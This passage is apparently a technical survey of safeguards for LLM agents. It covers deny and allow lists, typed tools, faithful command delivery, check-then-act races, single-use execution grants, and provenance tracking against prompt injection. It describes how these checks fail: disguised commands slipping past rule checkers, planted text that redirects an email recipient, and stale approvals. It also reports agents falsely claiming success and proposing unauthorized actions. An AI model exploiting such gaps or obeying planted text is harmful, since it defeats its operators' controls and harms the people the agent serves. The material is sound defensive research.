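*AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) describes a checker that tries to undo common disguises before it checks a command. It applies nine kinds of text rewriting without running any part of the command. It compares the original and every rewritten version with 170 rules and uses the strictest verdict, so an additional rewrite can reveal a danger but can't hide one.

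Yang tested the checker on 630 actions, about 95 of which involved disguises. It missed 6.4% of the 344 dangerous actions with the rewriting and 15.7% without it, a difference of about 32 actions. A check using fifty simple text patterns missed 85.2%. The 6.4% figure is probably too low, because Yang had added rules after seeing which of these actions the full system missed. The rewriting made no difference on Yang's other collection, which contains few disguised commands.

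Yang notes that nested disguises can still get through. By default, the checker allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so a command may run if none of the nine rewrites can undo its disguise. Users can have a person review unmatched actions instead, but that person would also have to review every harmless command that the rules don't cover.

### Inputs that the rule writer did not foresee

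A deny list blocks specific commands, while an allow list permits only the commands on it. A typed tool replaces a general command with one narrow operation that accepts only arguments in a fixed form, such as an order number. These three controls differ most when the agent proposes something that nobody anticipated.

| Method | What happens to an unforeseen input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | It runs. | The rule writer must find every harmful variant. |
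| Allow list | The engine refuses it or asks a person, unless a wildcard covers it. | Legitimate commands that are not on the list wait or fail. |
| Typed tool | The agent has no way to express it, or the tool rejects its form. | A developer must build a tool for every kind of task. |

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested how complete deny lists are in practice. They collected 1,709 lists from public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. A language model read the documentation of the programs on a standard Linux system and proposed ways each program could perform one of seven file operations, such as reading or deleting. They then ran the proposed commands in an isolated environment and kept only those that had the expected effect.

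Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of lists that blocked one way of performing it left another open. A list would need 217 more commands on average to block file reading completely. Lists were more likely to miss less popular programs, and programs that can do several things and have legitimate uses. The missing programs' short usage guides often mentioned the operation, so most of the gaps were not obscure features. The list built into Claude Code's auto mode also had a gap, which Chen and Lin reported to Anthropic.

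The study assumes that anyone who blocks one way of reading a file wants to block them all. Some users may only have wanted to prevent a common mistake, which an incomplete deny list can do. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly describe deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents" and not as security against a determined program.

An allow list handles unforeseen commands better, but it can interrupt so often that users give up on it. *Stop asking me* (2026) is one developer's account of spending a week on a list of more than 80 patterns for Claude Code. Prompts about chained commands continued, and the developer replaced the list with a broad permission. The problem may now be smaller because, according to its current documentation, Claude Code checks each part of a chain separately. The documentation for runok, a permission tool for agents, describes a case where Claude Code asked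 about an approved `git` command only because the agent had put a comment above it.

Asking a person to approve a command is also a weaker safeguard than refusing it. Chen and Lin cite a finding that users accept 93% of approval requests and conclude that many approve without thinking. The figure alone can't prove this, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But a user who sees dozens of needless prompts a day has less reason to read the next one closely.

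### Whether more rules would help

A month after the first *AgentTrust* paper, a second paper of the same name (Yang, 2026) argued that checking a command's text has a limit that writing more rules cannot remove. Yang divides dangerous actions into "lexical" threats, which contain telltale text such as a command to delete everything, and "semantic" threats, which look like ordinary work. An engineer repairing a service and a thief may read a stored password with exactly the same command, so any rule that checks only the command's text must treat both alike.

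To test whether the earlier system just had too few rules, Yang added rules for cloud services and software delivery to its 170. Yang wrote the new rules using development data, then tested them on 189 other actions. The table shows how often each method gave the correct verdict, with the language model Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Kind of action | Yang's label | 170 rules | With added rules | Opus 4.8 |
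|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes through the shell | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| System files and settings | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Sending data over the network | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Software delivery and infrastructure | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Installing packages | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring and harmless lookalikes | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
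| Databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The new rules left three semantic categories unchanged but improved network traffic by 13 points and software delivery by 12. The table labels both of these as semantic too, yet Yang concludes that the rules had no effect on the semantic categories. The categories are small, with about 24 actions on average, so a single action shifts the result by about four points.

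The original rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless ones. The added rules cut the misses to 33.3% without changing the false alarm rate, so the totals don't show the tradeoff Yang describes, in which a rule that catches a semantic attack must also block its harmless counterpart. Both error rates are still high. The original rules had scored about 95% on the two older collections, so much of their performance did not carry over to new material.

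The language model's success also weakens the claim that the twins look the same. If two actions were identical in everything the model could read, it would have no basis for telling them apart either. Most of Yang's example pairs differ somewhere in the call, such as in where the data goes or how much of it the agent reads. A deterministic rule can use these differences if software extracts them reliably. The argument holds fully only for pairs like the two password reads, which differ only in purpose.

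### Replacing commands with typed tools

A developer can also avoid the problem by not giving the agent a general command. If the shop's agent needs to look up orders, the developer can write the database query in advance and leave a blank for the order number. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as an instruction. The rule then has only one number to check, as it did with refunds.

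Yang's own pairs are a fair test of this reply.

| Harmless and harmful use of the same command | Possible typed tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sending usage figures, or sending passwords to an attacker | `send_usage_report(week)`, with the contents and destination set by the developers | The report itself may contain too much. |
| Uploading a finished program, or smuggling secrets into the same approved storage | `upload_build(build_id)`, which selects the file and its place in storage | Someone may have put a secret into the program. |
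| Reading a few records, or exporting the whole table | `find_orders(customer_id)`, with at most 100 results | Many small lookups can add up to an export. |
| Reading a password for a repair, or for a theft | `test_login(service)`, which reports success or failure and never displays the password | Some repairs may require the password itself. |
| Installing a well-known package, or a harmful imitation | `install(package)`, limited to reviewed versions | A reviewed package may contain hidden harmful code. |

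In most of these cases the tool doesn't need to judge the agent's purpose, because the agent can no longer express the harmful version. Yang's argument still holds where the good and bad purposes require the same effect. If an engineer needs to see the password, a rule can't approve the request from the call alone and needs another fact, such as an open repair ticket in a record that the agent can't write to.

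Typed tools fit work that developers can list in advance. LeanGuard guarded airline agents whose tools looked up, changed and cancelled bookings, and its rules could read the relevant arguments directly. If the shop's agent gets a request that no tool covers, such as splitting a refund between two cards, it must refuse or hand the case to a person until someone builds the tool.

This approach suits coding agents poorly, because their job is to write and run new programs. The tool `run_tests(project)` takes one simple argument, but it runs whatever the project's tests contain, and the agent may have just written those tests. Allowing only reviewed tests would rule out much of the work people use these agents for. The developer can instead let the tests run and limit which files and servers they can reach. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that the operating system can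 enforce such limits on a command and every process it starts, whatever the command does.

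## Keeping the executed call identical to the checked call

A policy engine's verdict is useful only if the call that runs is the one the engine checked, whereas an operating-system limit applies to whatever runs. Software between the engine and the tool can alter the call, and the call or the facts behind the verdict can change while the call waits to run.

### From the agent's text to the program

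A shell command passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect. Each one writes the command out for the next, which may interpret it by different rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the path into five steps, or hops.

| Hop | What happens | How the command can change |
|---|---|---|
| Serialization | The agent's program encodes the arguments and decodes them again. | A special character gains or loses its escape mark. |
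| Host wrapper | The program adds its own start-up text and hands the command to a shell. | Pairs of backslashes merge, or a long command loses its end. |
| Shell | The shell splits the command into words and fills in variables. | The command stops at its first line break. |
| Process interface | The operating system passes the words to the target program. | Quotation marks disappear, or one value becomes two. |
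| Target program | The program interprets its arguments. | It mistakes a file name for an option. |

Suppose an agent writes a command to delete one folder named "old reports". The quotation marks make the two words a single name. If an intermediate step drops the marks, the target program receives two names and deletes the folders "old" and "reports" instead. A rule engine that checked the agent's original text would have approved a different deletion from the one that ran.

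Yang and colleagues define intent-execution correspondence as the executed action matching the one the agent's call denotes under the tool's stated rules. "Intent" here means only what the call's text denotes, so the property still holds if the agent writes the wrong folder name and the program deletes the folder it named.

### What happened to 47,828 commands

The researchers collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had run on Windows, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Because rerunning the commands would have been unsafe, they recreated how each one was launched but replaced the program that would have executed it with a "witness", which only reports what it received.

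They then used the receiving program's own parser to decide whether the action had changed, because two different texts can mean the same thing. This method agreed with human annotators on all 115 pairs of sent and received texts. Plain text comparison reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning was the same.

Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the 7,491 calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The wrapper had removed backslashes from nearly all of the altered calls that ran. In 80.7% of those cases (535 of 663), the wrong action ran and the agent received no error message. Simpler commands were unchanged, so about 2.5% of all calls changed across both agents.

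These rates may not hold elsewhere. The path changed only 5 of 605 comparable calls in one outside developer's sessions and 2 of 52 in another's. On Linux, every command that an agent's program passed to its shell as an argument arrived as written, including 161,214 from Codex. The changes on Linux came from programs that typed the command into a terminal, rewrote it first or used a different shell from the one the agent expected.

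Agents often don't notice the problem. In a separate experiment on Windows, 13 models each had to save a project change with a message containing quotation marks. All wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success.

Yang and colleagues studied accidental changes, not attacks, and did not measure how often those changes would have altered a policy engine's verdict. Many of the changes probably only broke the command. The implications for guardrails are therefore inferences. A rule that checks the agent's text cannot guarantee anything about a command that a later hop rewrites, and an attacker who knew how a hop behaves might deliberately cause a change that helps them.

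Typed tools avoid the shell, but their inputs can still be reinterpreted. When one database server in the study received a table name that needed quotation marks, it returned a description of a table that did not exist and reported success.

### Delivering the command unchanged

Yang and colleagues also built INTACT, which repairs the path at the hop that the witness identified. It sends the command by a route that the faulty hop does not interpret. For Claude Code, it saves the command in a file and has the shell read that file. If no such route exists, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent what did not run. Adding more quotation marks rarely works, because the next hop interprets those too. Requoting every argument fixed only 3 of 30 faults that the researchers had introduced.

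To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, such as a file name with a space. They looked at 173 pairs in which the plain version had succeeded, the awkward one had failed and the path had altered a call. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions with only the path repaired, 137 of the awkward versions (79.2%) succeeded. The repair fixed none of 187 other failures in which the path had changed nothing, which suggests that the repair acts only on the path.

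Repairing one hop can leave a fault at another. *QuoteBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of 56 tasks, measured damage from the wrapper and found that either correct escaping or a temporary file removed it. But on one Windows set-up with faults at two hops, repairing the wrapper fixed only 31 of the 69 failures that the path had caused, while repairing both hops fixed all 69.

After INTACT's repair, the shell receives only an instruction to read a file, so a policy engine that checked this new text would have almost no information about the command. Yang and colleagues therefore require the permission rules to check the agent's original call, as their add-on for Claude Code does.

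### When the facts change after the check

A call can reach the tool unchanged and still be wrong by the time it runs. Suppose the engine confirms that nobody has refunded order 12345. Before the agent's refund goes through, an employee refunds the order by hand, and the customer is paid twice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and acts on it after it has stopped being true.

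In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps between an agent's tool calls. In 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks, an early call read something that had to stay unchanged for a later call to work as intended. Fusing risky pairs of calls into single tools cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Together with two other measures, this lowered the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. A gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after an agent has chosen where to click but before it clicks, so the click does something else.

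A shorter gap gives an attacker less time but is still a gap. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves this for any system that checks and executes in separate steps. Let s be the state of the records when the engine decides, and s* their state after an outside change:

check in s → records change from s to s* → execute in s*

If the action is acceptable in s but not in s*, the system carries out an unacceptable action even though it applied the rule correctly to s. Better rules don't prevent this, because the system never evaluates them on s*. A second check just before execution doesn't prevent it either, because the records can change after that check too. The guarantee holds only if the check and the action form one indivisible step, for instance inside a single database transaction.

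The proof assumes that a change can arrive at any moment, and it shows that a failure is possible, not that it is common. A shop that processed one request at a time would not have the problem. Fernandez places Cedar among the systems with separate steps, because the calling program carries out the action after Cedar has decided. Zhu and Wang's server repeats its checks after a person approves an action, but even then the records can change before the action runs, unless the recheck and the action form one indivisible step.

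### Approvals that cover something else

An action can also change after it is approved, as when a person approves running a script that the agent or someone else then edits. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, an approval still applied after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval had never covered what the agent executed.

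Santos-Grueiro also reports that two widely used toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without reading the approval again. In one test with OpenHands, the owner withdrew permission to publish code while agents were preparing it. A publishing service that checked only the code and its destination still published the code all twelve times, while a service that also checked the permission at the moment of publication never published it.

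Checking each fact separately at that moment can let through a call that no single approval authorizes. Suppose a customer approves a refund on Monday. The order changes on Tuesday, so the customer approves a new version, then withdraws the second approval. Monday's approval is still in force but covers the old version of the order, and Tuesday's covers the current version but has been withdrawn. A gate that checks separately whether some approval is in force and whether some approval matches the order would still allow the refund. Santos-Grueiro's design requires one complete approval to pass every test.

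### Binding an approval to one exact action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe how to tie a verdict to the action that runs. The first requirement is a canonical form, a single agreed way to write each request. Without it, one program could treat "40" and "40.00" as different refunds while another treats them as the same. Every value that affects the outcome must also be in the record before the engine decides. If the record omitted the currency, the engine might approve 40 dollars and the payment service might send 40 euros.

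The software then computes the record's digest, as in Zhu and Wang's claim check. Finding two different records with the same digest is practically impossible. The executor should run the canonical record itself, not the agent's original text, which it could interpret differently from the engine. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, likewise authorizes only a canonical action and its digest.

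In Wu and colleagues' design, an approval allows a separate component to issue an execution grant, a single-use, time-limited permission for one exact action. The agent can't act on the approval alone. A grant starts in the state ISSUED and ends as CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, and it can never return to ISSUED.

Suppose a customer agrees to keep a scratched coffee machine in return for $40, and the engine approves the refund. The shop's software stores:

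```
request = tool:      issue_refund
          order_id:  12345
          amount:    40.00
          currency:  USD
          pay_to:    original card

grant   = digest:    digest(request)
          expires:   15:10
          state:     ISSUED
```

When a request arrives with this grant, the executor runs the following check:

```
In one indivisible step:
    refuse unless grant.state = ISSUED
    refuse unless the time is before grant.expires
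    refuse unless digest(request) = grant.digest
    refuse unless the policy and records are unchanged
        and still allow the refund
    set grant.state = CONSUMED and pay
```

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The request arrives as approved at 15:02. | The shop pays $40 and the grant becomes CONSUMED. |
| Someone changes the amount to 400. | Refused, because the digest no longer matches. |
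| The agent sends the same request again after the payment. | Refused, because the grant is CONSUMED. |
| Two copies of the agent send the request at the same moment. | One payment goes through and the other request fails. |
| An employee refunds the order at 15:01. | Refused, because the records have changed. |
| The request arrives at 15:12. | Refused, because the grant has expired. |

The race between two copies is like the earlier one over a customer's refund total. If both copies read the grant's state as ISSUED before either changed it, the customer would receive $80. Checking and changing the state in one indivisible step prevents this, because the second copy always reads CONSUMED.

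Wu and colleagues ran this race 100 times with 32 simultaneous requests for one grant, and exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, a request competed with an attempt to revoke the grant, and no payment followed a revocation. The tests used a small program that kept its grants in memory and only simulated transfers, so they show that the rules can work as written, but they don't show that a real payment system follows them.

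### Repeats after a lost reply

A real shop usually can't update its own database and call an outside payment service in one indivisible step. If the payment service's reply is lost, the agent may ask for a new grant.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how retries can defeat permissions that each work only once. A user confirms one transfer of $500, which succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new permission for the same confirmation, and a second $500 leaves the account, even though each permission was used only once. In 10,152 test runs, uncertain outcomes frequently led agents to repeat an equivalent call.

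Their remedy is to keep a lasting record for each pair of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again about the $40 refund, it gets the existing record back instead of a new permission. Before contacting the payment service, the shop marks the record as "prepared" and attaches an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. A service that supports such keys returns the earlier result without paying again. If the service ignores the key, the shop can still limit how many refunds it approves, but it can't guarantee how many payments result.

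Xu and colleagues compared permissions that carry all these details with a plain server record that holds the same information. The two prevented repeats equally well, so the protection comes from storing what the customer confirmed, not from the design of the permission.

Sometimes the first attempt fails and the shop needs to replace it, but a request that seems to have failed may only be delayed and arrive after the replacement. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) therefore allows a replacement only once the payment service has confirmed that the first request had no effect and will be rejected if it arrives later. In each of 30 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a late attempt to confirm it and completed one replacement.

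### The price of exactness

Tong and colleagues also measured how much strict binding slows actions down. With their prototype, a typical action took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9, mostly because of repeated checks and writes to storage. They did not optimize the prototype, so a production version might be much faster.

The loss of useful work was more serious. In the strictest setting, the agent could make only the calls on an approved list, each once and with exactly the listed arguments. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks, compared with 41 without the guard, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, compared with 42. Across the two models, 38 failures occurred only with the guard, and in 33 of them the agent had called an approved tool with arguments that did not match the list.

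Looser approvals recovered some of this. In a later run, approvals that fixed the type of action and allowed three uses let the models complete 22 and 26 tasks, compared with 12 and 17 under exact approvals. None of the 864 attack attempts across the settings succeeded, but this is limited evidence for the guard because only 8 of 288 attempts had succeeded against the unprotected models. In a harder test, the researchers submitted 44 harmful sequences of calls directly, without needing to trick a model into making them. The guard blocked all of them and allowed 44 matching legitimate sequences.

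A shop could reserve exact grants for refunds and other payments, where the final amount and destination are known before approval. An agent searching through orders can't list its calls in advance, and a repeated search does little harm.

### An exact copy of the wrong action

None of these mechanisms can show that the approved action was right. Wu and colleagues give the example of a payment approved with the wrong recipient. Their design would detect a later change of recipient but accept the original mistake. Likewise, if the shop's agent misreads the complaint and proposes a $40 refund on the wrong order, and the customer confirms without looking, the grant ensures only that the shop pays that refund unchanged and no more than once.

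Tong and colleagues' tests avoided this problem because the approved lists came from the benchmark's own correct solutions. In practice, an agent often drafts the action that a person or an engine then approves. If planted text supplied the order number before the approval, a digest alone would protect the attacker's choice from later changes, because it contains no information about the authority behind each field. The action manifest in Context-to-Execution Integrity, a related design, also covers that authority.

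## Argument values planted by prompt injection

An execution grant stops anyone from changing a call after approval, even if an attacker chose the values in it. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to read a courier's damage report and email a summary to the warehouse. The agent proposes this call:

```
send_email(
    recipient = "claims@courier.example",
    body      = "Two of the ten machines arrived broken ..."
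)
```

The employee asked for an email to the warehouse, but the agent took the courier's address from text that someone had planted in the report. The recipient is an operative argument, so the description is true, and the email will go to the address in the call. The call also satisfies the shop's rule, because the agent may write to anyone in the address book and the courier is in it.

On another day, an employee might want the courier to have this summary, and the call would be identical. To tell the two cases apart, the engine needs a record of which sources influenced the recipient value, known as its provenance.

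### The confused deputy

Norman Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At a company that sold computer time, the compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

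The operating system applied its rule correctly, but the compiler used its own permission to write to a file named by someone who had no such permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. If users had to supply a capability for the output file, they could make the compiler write to the billing file only if they already had access to it.

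An agent is in the compiler's position because it acts with the shop's permissions but takes addresses, paths and account numbers from whatever it reads. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should only be evidence ends up selecting or authorizing an action.

Checks on format and range don't prevent this. They can confirm that an address is well formed or in the address book, or that an amount is below 500, but the attacker can still choose any value that passes. Such checks help most when few values pass. If the address book held only the warehouse, the attacker would have no other address to choose. In a test on 192 synthetic cases, Santos-Grueiro found that requiring correctly structured output stopped all use of malicious tools. But in every case, the call still ran with a value derived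 from attacker-writable text in a field that this text was not authorized to fill.

### A separate requirement for each argument

The shop could refuse every call that untrusted text has influenced, but that would also block the email the employee wanted, whose body has to come from the report. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, therefore set a separate requirement for each argument. Their monitor, PACT, ranks sources by trust:

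external material < tool output < user's request < trusted constants

It then assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. In `send_email`, the recipient is a target and must come from the user or a trusted constant, while the body is content and may come from anywhere.

When the agent combines two values, PACT keeps the sources of both and the lower of the two trust levels. An address from the report therefore still counts as external after passing through a summary or another tool. In a controlled test, removing this record of sources and trust levels between steps lowered the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%. Removing the roles left security unchanged but cut the share of legitimate actions allowed from 100% to 40%.

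The report supplies the body in both the legitimate email and the attack, but the recipient comes from the user in the legitimate email and from the report in the attack. A monitor that judges the whole call by whether any argument contains external material finds some in both, so it must block the legitimate email or allow the attack.

When the researchers supplied the correct provenance, PACT gave the right verdict in all 17 test scenarios. Microsoft's system for tracking information, FIDES, got eight wrong in a version that judged each call as a whole. The comparison is unfair because FIDES can also set requirements for individual arguments, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains.

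In a real deployment, PACT has to infer provenance by matching text, applying heuristics and asking a language model about the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues then ran this automatic version on AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt injection attacks.

| Model | Attacks stopped, no defence | Attacks stopped, PACT | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACT |
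|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 96.3% | 100% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.3% | 100% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.9% | 100% | 59.8% | 46.4% |

The benchmark had 27 attack tasks, so the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of them. PACT's perfect score depends on stopping one to three more attacks per model, which is weak evidence of how it would perform under heavier attack. For two other models, the paper's text and table conflict on whether PACT stopped every attack.

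Besides tracing a value to a source, a guardrail must check that the source has the authority to supply it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a tool built to catch honest mistakes. It uses language models to check whether evidence in the agent's context supports each part of a call. Compared with simply asking a model to judge the call, it cut the error rate on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. It can catch an address that the agent invented, but a check for traceability alone could accept the courier's address because that address is in the report.

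### A file path from a log, but not an approval

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), which Santos-Grueiro published in July 2026, controls how values from material an attacker could have written reach the fields that matter. Suppose a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test log, which could contain text from anyone who submits code to the project. The log contains the name of the file that failed, followed by a claim that a manager has approved the change.

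| Kind of state | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state (T) | The user's goal, the policy, approval records and other trusted sources | The developer's request |
| Writable context (W) | Anything an attacker could write or influence | The test log |
| Typed release (D) | A checked value that may pass from writable context to one particular field | The path of the failing file |
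| Opaque data (O) | Copied text that carries no authority | A log line quoted in a comment |
| Protected field (X) | A field that selects, authorizes or changes the effect | The path and the approval |

The central rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

In words, writable context may reach a protected field only through an authorized release. The model can suggest a path from the log, but trusted software has to normalize it, check that it lies within the permitted part of the project and issue the release. The release is valid for the path field only. The agent then proposes an edit:

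| Part of the call | Value | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| operation | edit a file | The developer's request and the policy | Accepted |
| file_path | src/refund_total.py | The log, through a release for this field | Accepted |
| approval_state | approved | The log | Rejected |
| comment | The log line naming the file | The log, as opaque data | Accepted |

The gate blocks the whole call because one protected field lacks authority. If the manager approves the change in the shop's own approval system, trusted software can fill the field from the approval record. The quoted log line is harmless only as long as nothing acts on it. If another agent later reads the comment, CXI again treats the text as writable context.

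A release limits an attacker's choice, but someone who controls the log could still steer the agent to the wrong file among those the check permits. If the shop permits every file in the project, the release gives little protection.

The new contents of the file need a different check, because the agent has to use the log to write a useful fix. CXI computes exactly what the edit would change in the project, and a validator must authorize that change. As with the digests in execution grants, the authorization doesn't apply to an altered edit or another version of the project. CXI doesn't guarantee that the validator accepts only good changes.

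### Authority to make the call at all

An attacker may not need to choose any argument. Planted text could persuade the agent to run a correct command a second time, or to issue a refund nobody requested on a real order. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee when all the arguments come from trusted sources.

CXI applies a second rule to the decision to call:

W ↛ Invoke unless W → D_call → Invoke

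Each call must use up an invocation capability, a permission that specifies the tool, operation, budget, position in the sequence and expiry time. A log entry can't create an invocation capability, whether it recommends a retry or influences the timing of a call or the number of calls in a batch.

The action manifest ties these permissions together. It is a record of one exact action that includes digests of the evidence for each protected field, of the authorization for the effect and of the authority to call. For a manifest m,

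Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) and Effects(m) and Invoke(m)

All three conditions must hold for the same manifest, so an attacker can't combine a path released for one edit, an approval for a second, and a permission to call for a third.

Santos-Grueiro compared the full CXI design with a simpler check based on the roles of arguments, similar to PACT. The simpler check rejected 12 of 20 attacks and CXI rejected all 20, while both accepted six legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro wrote these cases to test CXI's parts, so the results show which failures each part addresses but not how common those failures are.

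### The tasks that agents did not complete

Santos-Grueiro ran 400 episodes in which agents worked on code repositories. Agents safely completed 231 tasks (57.8%), and no unauthorized field, effect or call got through.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the agent's output | 73 |
| The proposed effect had no authorization | 61 |
| The action ran but did not solve the task | 35 |

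The 61 refusals are the most likely cases of the gate blocking useful work, though it may have been right to refuse some of those proposals. The design may also have caused the parsing failures, if an ordinary agent program would have accepted looser output. In the last group, the gate allowed the action, but the agent's fix was inadequate. Measuring the total work lost would require knowing how many of the 400 tasks the same agents would complete without CXI.

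Another 720 episodes on AgentDojo produced 199 safe completions, again with no escapes in the protected runs. Those episodes covered six conditions, so 199 out of 720 is not CXI's completion rate.

Like LeanGuard's zero, the absence of escapes shows only that the software followed its own policy. The gate did have unauthorized proposals to block. In one test that offered open-weight models an authorized and an unauthorized action, the models proposed an unauthorized field in 196 of 300 cases. Explaining the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67.

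Writing the policy also takes work. The evaluated tools had 149 fields, 85 of them protected. The first audit of the policy found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including approvals in natural language and releases that did not specify a destination field.

### Tracing causes through a graph

CXI attaches sources to each field, whereas FORGE records how events led to one another. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe this system, which they called PCAS in an earlier version. Its graph has a node for each message, tool call and tool result, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database language that can follow such arrows through any number of steps. In simplified form, one policy reads:

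```
Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e) if e depends on d and Tainted(d)

HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e) if e depends on d and HasSecret(d)

DENY a if a sends data outside
    and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
```

If the agent reads the courier's report and then a confidential customer file, any email it writes afterwards carries both labels, and the policy blocks the email if it is addressed to an outsider. When several agents work in parallel, a report that only another agent has read doesn't taint the email, even if the other agent read it earlier. Like LeanGuard's guarantee, this one assumes complete mediation and faithful observation.

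Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first, taken from FIDES, blocks consequential calls once untrusted material has entered the agent's context. The second checks individual arguments. A destination must appear in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source, and the user must have asked for that kind of action. In every row below, the program also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

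| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with checks on arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The agent completed almost twice as many tasks with checks on arguments as with the FIDES policy, with similar security. When there was no attack, its completion rate was still 21 points lower than with no additional defence. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked them. Excluding those, the attack success rate was 0.3% with the FIDES policy and 0.2% with the checks on arguments, and the remaining successes concerned what the agent wrote in its final answer. The comparison tests only FIDES's policy, because AgentDojo's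 ordinary agent lacks the planner that FIDES uses to keep untrusted text out of the context.

Provenance alone can't distinguish two values from the same source. If a customer asks for a refund on their most expensive order, the agent gets a list of orders, and every order number in it has the same provenance. For a similar request, to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies the largest file from the list and requires the agent's choice to match. If the agent has seen several lists with different largest files, FORGE refuses the deletion.

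### Which sources influenced the model's output

A rule can check whether an address appears in the user's request without having to determine which input influenced the address. That is harder to determine, because the model reads the request, the courier's report and a customer's file as one run of text. Software can follow each value through an ordinary program from one instruction to the next, but any part of a language model's output may depend on any part of its input. The model's own explanation doesn't resolve this, because it is also output and may depend on any of the same text.

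The safe assumption is that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and separately as public or secret. The model's output is untrusted if anything in its context was untrusted, and secret if anything was secret. This conservative labelling doesn't miss any influence, but it can severely restrict an agent after it opens a single email. Costa and colleagues measured how much the labelling limits GPT-4o on AgentDojo without any attacks.

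| Tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the damage report, the planner could have a second model, which has no tools, summarize the variable's contents, then send the summary to the warehouse without reading it. The planner would have chosen the recipient from trusted material, and only the body would be untrusted.

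This depends on a model that can handle variables well. On travel tasks, where many tools don't require a trusted context, the extra complexity hurt GPT-4o more than it helped. Switching to o1, a reasoning model, raised completion from 41% to 68%. Some losses remain even with a perfect model, because a task such as "pay the bill in this file" asks the agent to take its instructions from an untrusted source.

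After removing cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy permitted, Costa and colleagues judged that no attack succeeded with the policy on. Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent.

CXI also limits what a model reads before it writes a protected field. With open-weight models, CXI can generate each protected field from a separate prompt that contains only trusted state and the releases valid for that field. With hosted models, one component reads the untrusted text and extracts typed facts, and another writes the field without seeing that text. The shop's software can record what it sent to each component, but not what happens inside the provider's system.

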